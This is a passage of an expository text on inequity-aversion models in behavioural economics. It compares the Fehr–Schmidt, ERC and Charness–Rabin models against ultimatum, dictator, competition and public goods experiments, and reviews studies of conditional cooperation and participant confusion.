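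Fehr and Schmidt then calculated what a proposer facing these responders should offer. For a selfish proposer with $10, offering a quarter leaves $7.50 but only 60% of responders accept, for an average of $4.50. Offering a third leaves $6.67 and 90% accept, for an average of $6. Everyone accepts four ninths, which leaves $5.56. So even a selfish proposer offers a third. Four ninths becomes better once β exceeds 0.235, and half becomes better once β exceeds 0.5. About 30% of real proposers offered less than 40% of the money, another 30% offered between 40% and 50%, and 40% offered half. Fehr and Schmidt represented these three groups by β = 0, 0.25 and 0.6.

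They listed the values of α and β separately, because the two came from people in different roles. But the restriction β ≤ α allows only one way of combining them. The 40% of people with β = 0.6 must all have α of at least 0.6, and exactly 40% do. The population therefore consists of four types:

| Share of people | α | β | Rejects offers below | Offers as proposer | Gives as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
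| 30% | 0 | 0 | nothing | 33% | nothing |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 44% | nothing |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 44% | 50% | 50% |

The distribution fits the ultimatum game well. The table implies that 90% of responders accept an offer of $4 out of $10 and 60% accept $3, close to the 82% and 65% in the experiments that Levine used. This is hardly an independent test, since Fehr and Schmidt drew on those experiments among others. The table also implies that 70% of responders reject any offer below 20% of the total, somewhat above the usual 40% to 60%.

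The values for β are uncertain. The model would predict the same ultimatum offers if every 0.6 in the table were 0.51 or 0.9, although its predictions for public goods games would change. Among Andreoni and Miller's students, 14% always equalised payoffs, even when they were ahead and had to give up $2 to pass on $1. In the model, someone does this only if 3β is more than 2, so β must be above two thirds, which suggests that 0.6 is too low for some people.

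The part of Andreoni and Miller's experiment in which students could destroy money is a harder test for α. Some students had 20 tokens while the other participant had 110. This is about the same split as a 15% offer in an ultimatum game, though here no proposer had chosen it. By Fehr and Schmidt's values, 70% of these students should have made the tokens worthless (slightly more by Levine's), but hardly any did. If people do reject such divisions in the ultimatum game, they seem to be reacting to more than the size of the gap, perhaps to the proposer having chosen it.

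### Competition

Competition changes the outcome even if nobody's preferences change. In a 1991 experiment by Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir, nine proposers each offered a share of the same sum to one responder, who could accept or reject the highest offer. The winning proposer kept the rest, and the others got nothing. In all four countries where they ran the game, the responder was getting almost the whole sum after five or six rounds.

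When nine proposers compete to divide $10 with a responder, even the most inequity-averse type in the table (α = 4, β = 0.6) would rather outbid a rival's offer of $8 than let it win. If this player does not outbid the rival, they get nothing, are $8 behind the responder and $2 behind the winner, and have a utility of −(4/9) × 10 = −4.4. If they win by bidding a few cents more than $8, they get almost $2, are $6 behind the responder and $2 ahead of each of the eight losers, and have a utility of about 2 − (4/9) × 6 − (0.6/9) × 16 = −1.7. The same reasoning applies at $9 and at $9.90. Fehr and Schmidt proved that the responder ends up with everything whatever the values of α and β, as long as there are at least two proposers.

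When responders compete, most of the money goes to the proposer. Güth, Marchand and Rulliere (1997) had one proposer offer a share of 50 francs to five responders, who decided at the same time. One responder, drawn at random from those who accepted, received the share. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15%.

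Suppose the offer is $1 out of $10 and the responder has α = 1 and β = 0.6. In the ordinary ultimatum game, accepting is worth 1 − 8 = −7 and rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects. With four rivals who will accept, rejecting no longer prevents the unequal split. A responder who rejects gets nothing and ends up $9 behind the proposer and $1 behind the winning rival, which is worth −(9 + 1)/5 = −2. Accepting and being drawn is worth 1 − 8/5 − (0.6 × 4)/5 = −1.08.

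Responders could still hold out for more if all were ready to reject low offers. For five responders with α = 1 and β = 0.6, the highest offer this threat can support is 22%, compared with 33% for a single responder. The least inequity-averse responder sets the limit, so one responder with α = 0 reduces it to zero. With the distribution in the table, 83% of groups of five contain at least one such responder, which agrees reasonably well with the experiment.

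In each case, no competitor can make the outcome more equal by acting alone. Fehr and Schmidt proposed testing this with a variation in which the responder may pick any of the offers and the chosen proposer may then withdraw, leaving everyone with nothing. The proposer above who won with an offer of $8 would withdraw, since a utility of zero is better than −1.7. No proposer with β below 1 would withdraw an offer of $5, so the responder might do better to choose one, and bidding would become much less fierce.

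Employment resembles this variation more than a market for goods does, because a worker who accepts a low wage can still work less. In experiments by Fehr, Gächter and Kirchsteiger, workers competed for jobs, and those hired then chose a costly level of effort. Firms kept paying well above the minimum, and better-paid workers chose higher effort. In the model, a worker with a high β who is ahead of the firm raises effort to close the gap, which makes a generous wage profitable.

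The results of Kagel and Wolfe (2001) are hard to reconcile with this way of comparing payoffs. In their experiment, a proposer divided $15 among three people, and the experimenters picked one of the other two at random to accept or reject. If that person rejected, the proposer and the responder got nothing, but the third person received a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the treatment. If the proposer keeps $10, offers the third person $2 and offers $3 to a responder with α = 1 and β = 0.6, accepting is worth −0.8 to the responder. Rejecting is worth 0 without a prize, but −6 if the third person gets $12, so the largest prize should have eliminated nearly all rejections. Responders rejected 21% of offers without a prize and 20% with the $12 prize. Bereby-Meyer and Niederle later ran a similar game and also found that a prize for the third person did not make responders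 more willing to accept low offers.

Cooper and Kagel conclude that these results cast doubt on the explanation of competitive markets, which relies on players comparing themselves with their rivals. The doubt seems justified for the formula, but the explanation of markets may not need that comparison. A responder who compares themselves only with the proposer, and knows that somebody else will accept $1, still does better by accepting, because they end up $8 behind with $1 instead of $9 behind with nothing. In Kagel and Wolfe's game, by contrast, a rejection took the proposer's money away, and that may be all the responders cared about.

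### Shares instead of differences

A year after Fehr and Schmidt, Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, published another model of inequity aversion. The letters stand for equity, reciprocity and competition. In this model, a player's utility depends on two numbers only, their own payoff and their share of the total:

*uᵢ* = *vᵢ*(*πᵢ*, *σᵢ*), where *σᵢ* = *πᵢ*/(*π₁* + … + *πₙ*).

If everyone gets nothing, each player's share counts as 1/*n*. For a given share, players never prefer less money. For a given amount of money, their utility is highest at a share of exactly 1/*n* and falls at an increasing rate as the share moves away from it. The model assumes only this general shape, not a specific formula. Like Fehr and Schmidt's, it allows people to differ and can account for gifts in the dictator game, rejections in the ultimatum game and selfish outcomes in markets.

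In the dictator game, ERC can explain a gift of 30% but not an even split, while the reverse is true of Fehr and Schmidt's model. In ERC, a dictator who keeps slightly more than half loses almost no utility from the inequality, so dictators who want more money always keep more than half.

The two models also make different predictions when the stakes rise. If every payoff doubles, Fehr and Schmidt's utility doubles too, so responders should reject the same percentage offers at any stake. In ERC, rejecting a small share becomes too expensive when the total is large enough. Slonim and Roth's results from Slovakia are closer to ERC. Raising the stakes from 60 to 1,500 crowns reduced the rejection rate for offers below half from 26% to 14%. Andersen and colleagues (2011) made their largest stake a thousand times their smallest, and worded the instructions to encourage low offers. At the highest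 stake, responders rejected only one offer out of 24, although more than three quarters of proposers had offered less than 20%. The table above implies that about 70% of responders should have rejected offers that low.

Camerer devised a variant of the ultimatum game that is awkward for ERC. Rejecting an offer leaves both players with 10% of what the proposer suggested, instead of nothing. Rejection then costs the responder money without changing either player's share, so under ERC responders accept every offer. A Fehr–Schmidt responder with α = 1 who is offered $2 out of $10 has a utility of −4 from accepting and −0.4 from rejecting, so still rejects. Probably few people would stop rejecting insulting offers because of this change.

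### Telling the two models apart

With two players, the models often make the same predictions, because you can tell who is ahead from either a player's share or the gap between the players. With three or more, their predictions can differ. Suppose you receive $10 whatever happens, and you choose whether two other people get $10 each or one gets $5 and the other $15.

The total is $30 either way and your share is one third, so in ERC you are indifferent. In Fehr and Schmidt's model the first option has a utility of 10. In the second you are $5 ahead of one person and $5 behind the other, so the utility is

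10 − (α/2) × 5 − (β/2) × 5 = 10 − 2.5(α + β),

or 6 for someone with α = 1 and β = 0.6. Anybody who dislikes inequality at all prefers the first option. The preference does not come from a concern for equality between the other two, though. If the choice were between $12 each and a division of $11 and $13, you would be indifferent in both models, because the total distance by which you are behind is the same.

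Charness and Rabin (2002) asked people to choose between 575 for each of three players and a division of 900, 300 and 600, with the chooser getting the 600. The chooser receives one third of the total either way, so ERC predicts that they take the extra 25, but 54% chose equal payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that choice for everyone with α + β above 1/6, which is 70% of people in their distribution. The 46% who chose the unequal division may have wanted the extra money.

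In a second test, Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) let an observer punish a dictator. The dictator had a sum such as $100 and could give some of it to a recipient who had nothing. The observer had $50 and could then pay to reduce the dictator's payoff by $3 for every dollar spent. The observer has a third of the $150 total, so in ERC there is never a reason to punish, but about 60% of observers did. If the dictator gives nothing, a dollar spent on punishment changes a Fehr–Schmidt observer's utility by −1 + α + β/2, because it narrows the gap with the dictator by $2 and the gap with the recipient by $1. The two most averse types, 40% of people, should therefore punish. This prediction is too low, but it is closer than ERC's prediction that nobody punishes.

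In their 2006 survey, Fehr and Schmidt argue from such cases that people do not compare themselves with an average. Someone who only wants a fair share of the total also has no reason to punish one person rather than another, but punishers in experiments do choose their targets.

The results of Güth and van Damme's three-person ultimatum game are consistent with both ERC and Fehr and Schmidt's model, though they seem at first to favour ERC. A proposer divides money with a responder and a passive third person. Proposers gave the third person little or nothing, and no responder clearly rejected an offer on that person's behalf. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, if the proposer and the responder both get *x* and the third person gets nothing, accepting is worth *x*(1 − β/2) to the responder, which is always positive.

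Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, compared the models more systematically. Participants made one-shot choices between divisions of money, and in several of these the two models predicted opposite choices by design. Fehr and Schmidt's model did better overall, but it did very poorly when one option gave somebody more and nobody less. A player with a positive α who gets $10 either way would rather a richer person got $15 than $20, and participants often did not share that preference. According to Capraro and colleagues, in the published version of the study the model outperformed ERC only because of cases where it favoured the same option as a maximin preference would. People who chose as the model predicted may therefore have been trying to help whoever had least, rather than to reduce the gap between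 themselves and others.

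## Experiments that set the total payoff against equality

In the usual games, a single generous choice often raises the lowest payoff, narrows the gap between players and increases the total, so it is hard to tell which of these the player was aiming for. In the running example, cooperating with a cooperator instead of defecting raises the lowest payoff from $7 to $14, closes the gap and increases the total from $24 to $28. Experimenters therefore designed choices in which these aims conflict.

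Suppose you receive 400 whatever you do, and you decide whether another person receives 400 or 750. A payoff-sum maximiser picks 750, while an inequity-averse person picks 400 because 750 would leave them 350 behind. A selfish person is indifferent, and so is someone who cares only about the lowest payoff, which is 400 either way. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, gave this choice to 26 people at Berkeley, where 100 units were worth a dollar. Eight chose 400 and 18 chose 750.

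To compare the theories, they wrote a utility function for two players that contains them all as special cases:

(1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × other's payoff, for a player who is ahead,

(1 − σ) × own payoff + σ × other's payoff, for a player who is behind.

If ρ and σ are both zero, the player is selfish, and if both are 1/2, the player maximises the sum. Fehr and Schmidt's model is the case where ρ = β and σ = −α, so inequity aversion means a positive ρ and a negative σ. For competitive players, who want to do as well as possible relative to the other person, neither parameter is positive. Charness and Rabin favoured what they called social welfare preferences, with both parameters positive and ρ at least as large as σ. Such a player values everybody's money, but a poorer person's more than a richer person's.

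### What a class of preferences rules out

Charness and Rabin ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In seven of the two-player games only one player had a choice, so the decider had no other player's move to react to or predict. The table merges two of these seven, which were the same game played in different cities, and lists the decider's payoff first.

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Chose option 2 | Inequity aversion allows | Social welfare preferences allow |
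|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 400, 750 | 69% of 26 | option 1 | option 2 |
| 400, 400 | 375, 750 | 49% of 80 | option 1 | either |
| 600, 300 | 500, 700 | 33% of 36 | either | either |
| 700, 200 | 600, 600 | 73% of 22 | either | either |
| 800, 0 | 400, 400 | 22% of 32 | either | either |
| 200, 800 | 0, 0 | 0% of 36 | either | option 1 |

In the third and fourth rows, the decider can pay 100 to give the other person 400. If people put a single weight on others' payoffs, the same share should pay in both cases. But 73% paid when doing so made the payoffs equal, and only 33% paid when it put the other person ahead. The groups were small and came from different cities, but a gap that large suggests people care less about somebody who will end up richer than them.

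People may care less about someone who is ahead of them without being hostile. About half the deciders in the second row gave up 25 so that a person who would end up well ahead of them could gain 350, which an inequity-averse person would never do. In the last row, nobody left both players with nothing to avoid a split of 200 and 800, although Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 parameter values imply that 70% of people would.

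Charness and Rabin counted how many of the 232 decisions in these games were consistent with each class of preferences, letting the parameters differ between people. Selfishness was consistent with 68% of the decisions, competitive preferences with 60%, inequity aversion with 75% and social welfare preferences with 97%.

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because social welfare preferences allow either option in four rows of the table, which hold 170 of the 232 decisions. They rule out an option in only two games. In those games 54 of 62 decisions agree with them, but 36 of the 54 come from the game in which the alternative left both players with nothing. Inequity aversion makes a definite prediction for 106 decisions and gets 49 right, slightly worse than chance. The data therefore count against inequity aversion but are not a severe test of social welfare preferences. The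 two classes make opposite predictions only in the first row, where 18 decisions fit social welfare preferences and 8 fit inequity aversion.

An experiment by Charness and Grosskopf, which Charness and Rabin also report, is more informative because people had to give up money either to raise the total payoff or to make payoffs equal. Of 108 people, 67% took 600 pesetas instead of 625 to raise another person's payoff from 625 to 1,200. Only 12% took the same cut to keep the other person's payoff at 600, equal to their own, instead of 1,200. In a variant, people received 600 pesetas for certain and chose any payoff for the other person between 300 and 1,200. There, 74% chose the maximum, 10% chose equality and 8% gave the other person less than they received themselves.

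Charness and Rabin also fitted a single pair of parameters to all 903 choices that deciders and second movers made. The estimate of ρ was 0.42, which means a weight of about 0.73 on a poorer person's payoff in the linear utility. The estimate of σ was −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. On average, people were generous to those who had less and ignored the payoffs of those who had more, but this average combines people who pay to help a richer person with people who would rather reduce that person's payoff.

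### The lowest payoff and the total

For larger groups, Charness and Rabin proposed the utility

(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff].

Here λ measures how much a person cares about the group, and δ measures how much weight they give the lowest payoff relative to the total. At λ = 1, the person maximises the payoff sum if δ = 0 and the lowest payoff (pure maximin) if δ = 1. Other researchers call the combination of these two concerns quasi-maximin.

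Two of the three-player games help to measure δ. The decider divided money between two other people without knowing their own payoff, which the choice did not affect. When the choice was between 400 each and a split of 750 and 375, 46% of 24 deciders chose 400 each. When the alternative was 1,200 and nothing, 82% of 22 did. If the decider's own payoff is not the lowest, the formula implies that people who chose equality had a δ above 0.93 in the first case and above 0.5 in the second. That would mean nearly half the deciders in the first case were willing to reduce the group's total by 325 to give one person 25 more. It seems likelier that some of them wanted the two strangers to receive the same amount, a motive that neither this formula nor Fehr and Schmidt's includes.

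In the published version of their study, from 2004, Engelmann and Strobel set these motives against each other in three-person groups. The 586 participants were students in introductory economics lectures in Berlin, and each chose once among three divisions of money. The experimenters then formed groups and drew the roles by lot, and only the choice of the person drawn as decider counted. Thirty students chose in each game below. Payoffs are in German marks, each worth about half a dollar, and the decider's payoff is the middle number. Option A always has the largest total.

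| Game | A | B | C | Fehr–Schmidt predicts | Maximin predicts | Chose A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, motives agree | 17, 10, 9 | 18, 10, 5 | 19, 10, 1 | A | A | 87%, 7%, 7% |
| Tax, motives conflict | 21, 12, 3 | 17, 12, 4 | 13, 12, 5 | C | C | 40%, 17%, 43% |
| Envy | 16, 8, 5 | 13, 8, 3 | 10, 8, 1 | C | A | 70%, 27%, 3% |
| Rich decider | 11, 12, 2 | 8, 12, 3 | 5, 12, 4 | A | C | 27%, 20%, 53% |
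| Poor decider | 14, 4, 5 | 11, 4, 6 | 8, 4, 7 | C | any | 60%, 7%, 33% |

The tax games resemble a middle earner voting on how much to take from a richer person to help a poorer one. Students overwhelmingly chose the option that was best on every measure when there was one, but split almost evenly when the option with the largest total payoff gave the poorest person less.

In the envy game, a decider who moves from A to C takes 6 marks from a richer person and 4 from a poorer one and gives them to nobody. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model, the decider should prefer C, because being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, but only one student of 30 chose it. In another version, Engelmann and Strobel paid the decider 7 marks for A and 9 for C. A selfish person should also choose C in this version, but 77% gave up the 2 marks and chose A.

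In a regression on all the games together, the total payoff and the lowest payoff both helped to predict choices, while Fehr and Schmidt's two inequality terms added nothing significant. But when Engelmann and Strobel left out the lowest payoff, Fehr and Schmidt's measure of inequality became highly significant.

Their own explanation also fails to account for some choices in the poor-decider game. The lowest payoff is always the decider's 4 marks, so anyone who cares at all about the total should choose A, but a third chose C.

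### Caring about everybody's payoff

Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, tested the defining assumption of both kinds of model. They gave 30 pairs of people $10 each and let one member of each pair, the dictator, pass money to the other, which the experimenters tripled. Because both start with the same amount, each dollar passed puts the dictator further behind, so both inequity-aversion models predict that nobody passes anything. But 63% of dictators passed money, and the average gift was $3.60. Charness and Rabin's formula allows gifts here, but only of the full $10, and about half of the dictators gave part of it.

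In two further experiments the decider received $10 regardless of the choice and chose payoffs for three other people. One offered 33 deciders the options (0, 6, 6), (0, 15, 15) and (0, 2, 33). One person gets nothing under every option, so quasi-maximin favours the largest total, (0, 2, 33), but only 15% chose it. Another 15% chose (0, 6, 6), the option Fehr and Schmidt's model favours. The other 70% chose (0, 15, 15).

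The second experiment offered 32 deciders a choice of three allocations: (0, 15, 15), (3, 12, 15) and (4, 5, 21). Each totals 30, so quasi-maximin favours the one with the highest minimum, (4, 5, 21). Two people chose it, and 88% chose (3, 12, 15), as Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts.

The deciders evidently considered people in the middle, since most would not take 7 from the next person to raise the lowest payoff from 3 to 4. Cox and Sadiraj proposed a curved utility much like Andreoni and Miller's, but for several people and with a larger weight on those who have less than the decider. Adding up the square roots of the others' payoffs illustrates the idea, because a dollar then counts for more when it goes to somebody poorer. The sums for the three options, in order, are 4.9, 7.7 and 7.2 in the first experiment and 7.7, 9.1 and 8.8 in the second, so the most popular option has the highest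 sum in both.

This utility function fits Engelmann and Strobel's games less well. When the decider is the richest or the poorest of the three players, C is not the best option at any curvature that Cox and Sadiraj allow. Yet 53% of the richest deciders and 33% of the poorest chose C.

### Economists and everybody else

Engelmann and Strobel's participants were all in economics lectures. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, argued that this explained much of their preference for larger totals, because economists learn early that a larger total is desirable, and people who already agree may be more likely to study economics. The *American Economic Review* published their comment in 2006, along with another by Bolton and Ockenfels and a reply by Engelmann and Strobel.

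Fehr and colleagues ran the poor-decider game again with several groups, this time telling the deciders their role in advance:

| Participants | Number | A (largest total) | B | C (most equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Berlin (original) | 30 | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| Economics students, Munich | 109 | 58% | 15% | 28% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 58 | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| Other students, Munich | 83 | 25% | 20% | 54% |
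| Other students, Zurich | 36 | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Law and medical students and bank employees, Zurich | 162 | 33% | 15% | 52% |

Of the 281 new participants from outside economics, 53% chose the most equal division and 29% chose the largest total. Of the 167 new economics students, 29% chose the most equal division and 56% chose the largest total. Results from a tax game were similar, though the difference between economists and others in Zurich was smaller.

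Economics students' preference for a higher total payoff probably depends more on who chooses to study economics than on what they are taught. Engelmann and Strobel ran their sessions in the first weeks of the introductory course, when students had heard few lectures, and third-semester economics students in Zurich did not favour the total more than first-years in Munich did.

Other traits mattered less. Women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to choose the equal division, and whether people placed themselves on the political left or right made no difference. The 62 bank employees, none with a college education, chose much as the students did. Fehr and Schmidt, in *The Role of Equality, Efficiency, and Rawlsian Motives in Social Preferences*, had also found that adult academics and senior citizens valued equality much more than the total payoff. These samples are more varied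 than student samples, but they do not represent whole populations.

Fehr and colleagues also objected to Engelmann and Strobel's regression. The total, the decider's own payoff and the two inequality terms are linearly dependent, so the analyst has to drop one, and that choice determines which of the others look important. If the analyst drops the term for being ahead, for instance, the total is no longer significant. The objection seems right, but it does not affect the raw choices, such as the fact that almost no one chose C in the envy game.

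Economics students' preferences cannot explain all the generosity towards richer people either. Charness and Rabin recruited mostly economics and business students in Barcelona and a wider mixture at Berkeley. In Barcelona 48% gave up 25 to raise the other person from 400 to 750, and at Berkeley 50% did. The results may differ from those of the poor-decider game because only the decider lost money when the richer person gained. In the poor-decider game, choosing A over C gives the richest person 6 marks more and the next poorest 2 marks less, and most people outside economics refused to do this.

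It is unclear how many of those who chose C were averse to inequality in Fehr and Schmidt's sense, because other motives also favour C. Fehr and colleagues regard the game as a clean test because the lowest payoff never changes, but C also raises the second-lowest payoff from 5 to 7. That would appeal to someone who cares about poorer people in general and not just the very poorest, a preference Charness and Rabin thought more realistic than their own formula. Competitive people would also choose C, since it leaves the others with less in total. When equality only meant that a richer person got less, about a third chose it if it was free, and 12% if it cost 25 pesetas.

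The share of people choosing the largest total also depends on what they did just beforehand. Fehr and colleagues had some economics students play an ultimatum game before making these choices. The share fell by 25 percentage points in the tax game and 15 in the poor-decider game, although the options and payoffs were the same. Fehr and colleagues suspect that bargaining had led the students to see each other as opponents, but they want other experiments to confirm this. Money already won or lost in the ultimatum game might also have affected the choices.

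## Cooperation and reciprocity when players move at the same time

Players in a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma or public goods game must predict each other's choices, and how much their predictions matter depends on their preferences. Wolff (2017) follows Weibull in calling the payoffs alone a "public-good protocol", which may or may not be a public goods game once the players' preferences are added.

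The table shows the utilities of four kinds of player in the running example. The selfish player's utilities equal the payoffs. The last row uses the average parameters that Charness and Rabin estimated, with σ rounded to zero.

| Player's preferences | Both cooperate | Only this player defects | Only this player cooperates | Both defect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 14 | 17 | 7 | 10 | Defect |
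| Payoff-sum maximiser | 28 | 24 | 24 | 20 | Cooperate |
| Inequity-averse, α = 1, β = 0.6 | 14 | 11 | −3 | 10 | Match the other |
| Charness–Rabin average, ρ = 0.42, σ = 0 | 14 | 12.8 | 7 | 10 | Match the other |

Exploiting a cooperator gives an inequity-averse player a utility of 17 − 10β, so cooperating is at least as good when β is 0.3 or more. Cooperating with a defector gives 7 − 10α, which is always less than the 10 from defecting. A player with β of 0.3 or more is therefore a conditional cooperator, willing to cooperate if and only if they expect the other player to. This behaviour follows from preferences about money alone, whereas players in Rabin's model of reciprocity reward kindness and punish malice.

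Other preferences besides inequity aversion can produce this pattern. Cooperating always costs $3 and gives the other player $7, but a cooperator would otherwise be the poorer player, while a defector will end up the richer one. Anyone who puts a weight of more than 3/7 on a poorer person's payoff and less than 3/7 on a richer person's payoff will match the other player's choice. Charness and Rabin's average participant does this without any hostility to richer people.

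### How sure a player has to be

Two players who both want to match have two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If *p* is the probability that the other player cooperates, the player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 gets 14*p* − 3(1 − *p*) from cooperating and 11*p* + 10(1 − *p*) from defecting. Cooperating is better only if *p* is at least 13/16, or about 81%. For the general case, the condition is

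*p* ≥ (3 + 10α)/(10α + 10β).

A higher α makes a player more cautious, because being the only cooperator hurts more. With α = 4 and β = 0.6, *p* must be at least 93%. The player in the first section with utilities of 14, 12, 10 and 4 needed only 75%. But those utilities correspond to α = 0.3 and β = 0.5, which Fehr and Schmidt exclude because being ahead would bother this player more than being behind. Under their restrictions, players in the running example cooperate only if they are more than 65% sure that the other player will cooperate.

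This is hard to reconcile with how often people cooperate. In the 1999 parameter distribution, only 40% of people have a β of 0.3 or more, so both members of a random pair do in 16% of cases. A player who knows the distribution but not the other person therefore expects cooperation with a probability of at most 40%, about half of what even the less cautious of the two types needs to cooperate. The model predicts that everybody defects, but probably between 40% and 50% of people cooperate. Either they are far too optimistic about each other or something else makes them cooperate.

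The public goods version of the game adds more equilibria. Each dollar a player contributes costs 30 cents net and lowers that player's payoff by a dollar relative to the other's. A player with β above 0.3 therefore matches a $5 contribution exactly. Any amount can be an equilibrium if both players contribute it. This could help explain why so many people contribute half, which the linear utility cannot explain. However, the model does not predict which amount people will choose.

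A player who moves second knows what the first player chose. Fehr and Schmidt point out that a selfish first mover should therefore cooperate if the second mover is likely enough to match. In the running example, a 43% chance is enough for a selfish first mover, but one with α = 1 needs 76%, so the more fair-minded player is more reluctant to cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments by Watabe and colleagues and by Hayashi and colleagues in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who moved simultaneously.

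In *Social preferences and the variability of conditional cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues had participants play eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Most second movers matched cooperation in some games and defected regardless in others. Inequity aversion allows for this, because the β a second mover needs to match cooperation depends on the payoffs. It is 0.3 in the running example, but 0.24 in the game that paid 600, 500, 400 and 180.

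### Larger groups and the final round

Fehr and Schmidt's Proposition 4 covers public goods games with any number of players. A player who contributes a dollar loses 1 − *m* and also falls a dollar relative to everybody else, because the pool pays all players the same. From this they derive three results:

- A player with *m* + β below 1 contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Reducing one's lead by a dollar is worth at most β, which is less than the cost.
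- If the number *k* of such players is more than *m*(*n* − 1)/2, the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes.
- If *k* is small enough, there are also equilibria in which those *k* players contribute nothing and all the others contribute the same amount, which can be anything up to the full endowment. "Small enough" means that *k*/(*n* − 1) is below (*m* + β − 1)/(α + β) for every contributor.

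In a group of four with *m* = 0.5, suppose everyone has α = 1 and β = 0.6 and contributes the full endowment. A player who holds back a dollar gains 50 cents but moves a dollar ahead of all three others, which lowers utility by 0.6, so nobody holds back. If one of the four is instead selfish and contributes nothing, a contributor who holds back a dollar still gains 50 cents. Doing so also closes the gap with the free rider by a dollar, which raises utility by 0.33, and puts the contributor ahead of only two people, which lowers it by 0.4. Holding back now raises utility by 0.43 overall, so cooperation collapses.

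With these payoffs, a single free rider always rules out contributions, so all four members must have a β above 0.5 for anyone to contribute. 40% of people do, so this happens in 0.4⁴, or 2.56%, of groups. Even then, giving nothing is also an equilibrium.

Fehr and Schmidt compared this prediction with the final rounds of repeated public goods games. Across 12 sets of results with 1,042 participants in total, 73% gave nothing in the last round. They chose final rounds because people may need experience to understand a game well enough to play an equilibrium, and because the last round leaves no future cooperation to protect. Free riding was also less common when the marginal return was higher, as the model predicts. In Isaac and Walker's experiments, the rate was 83% with *m* = 0.3 and 57% with *m* = 0.75.

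The model predicts behaviour much less accurately when people play only once. Barcelo and Capraro tested groups of four with the same payoffs as this example (*m* = 0.5). People contributed 39% of their money on average, and only 48% gave nothing. Optimism about others is not a plausible explanation, since a player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 contributes only if they expect fewer than about 6% of the others to free ride. The effect of the marginal return is also less clear in one-shot games. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that contributions did not rise with the return.

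Players in the last round have no future rounds to consider, but they have already watched others free ride, and a conditional cooperator who has seen that will stop contributing. The 73% is therefore good evidence of how groups end up playing, but poor evidence of what strangers do when they meet once. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that their model cannot explain how play changes over time.

Inequity aversion does explain why punishment raises contributions so much. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, players could pay to reduce others' earnings after seeing everyone's contributions, and about 80% contributed everything in the final round. Punishment costs the punisher less than it costs the free rider, so a player with a high α may be willing to pay for it, and the threat can keep selfish players contributing. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61% of randomly drawn groups of four could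 sustain full contributions this way.

### Measuring conditional cooperation

To test whether people match others' contributions, an experimenter has to separate their preferences from their expectations about others. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, did this with 44 students in Zurich, none of them economists, who played once in groups of four with 20 tokens each and *m* = 0.4. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, the experimenters used the table for one randomly chosen member and the ordinary contributions for the other three. When filling in the table, students therefore did not have to guess what the others would do. Someone maximising their own payoff would enter zero everywhere.

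Half of the students (22) gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Six matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The ordinary contributions averaged 6.7 tokens, a third of the endowment. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, accounting for about 62% of people.

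Neither the linear utility nor a simple warm glow can produce this pattern, because in both the value of giving another token does not depend on what the others have given. Inequity aversion can produce it for anyone with a β of at least 0.6. By the 1999 values, 40% of people meet that threshold, reasonably close to the half that Fischbacher and colleagues found.

But only four students matched the average exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave less. Fischbacher and colleagues called this a self-serving bias, but inequity aversion can explain it too. Suppose the other three players gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. Every token up to the fourth reduces a player's lead over all three. The fifth reduces the lead over only two and puts the player behind the third. At *m* = 0.4, no player who satisfies Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions would give more than 4. Students saw only the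 average, but they might have guessed that some people gave less than that.

Fischbacher and colleagues thought this bias could explain why contributions nearly always decline in repeated games. If many people give a little less than they expect from others, and some give nothing, contributions fall from round to round even though nobody's preferences change.

### Confusion and computer partners

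The table of contributions measures a social preference only if people understand the payoffs. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, doubted that participants do. They had them play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution, and found the same types of player, in the same proportions, as when people played with each other. Players who misunderstood how to maximise their income contributed more, and the usual control questions did not ensure understanding.

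In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) repeated the test with 845 people. Each filled in the table twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers that would contribute random amounts. The instructions said that only the participant's own earnings were at stake in the computer version.

| | With humans | With computers |
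|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |

Only 7% of participants matched other people's contributions and gave computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should. Another 65% matched both people and computers. Burton-Chellew and colleagues think that many participants mistake the game for one in which the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. Having to fill in a table with 21 separate answers may well encourage the mistake. When the experimenters filled in the maximum contribution in advance, only one of 64 people changed every entry to zero for the computers.

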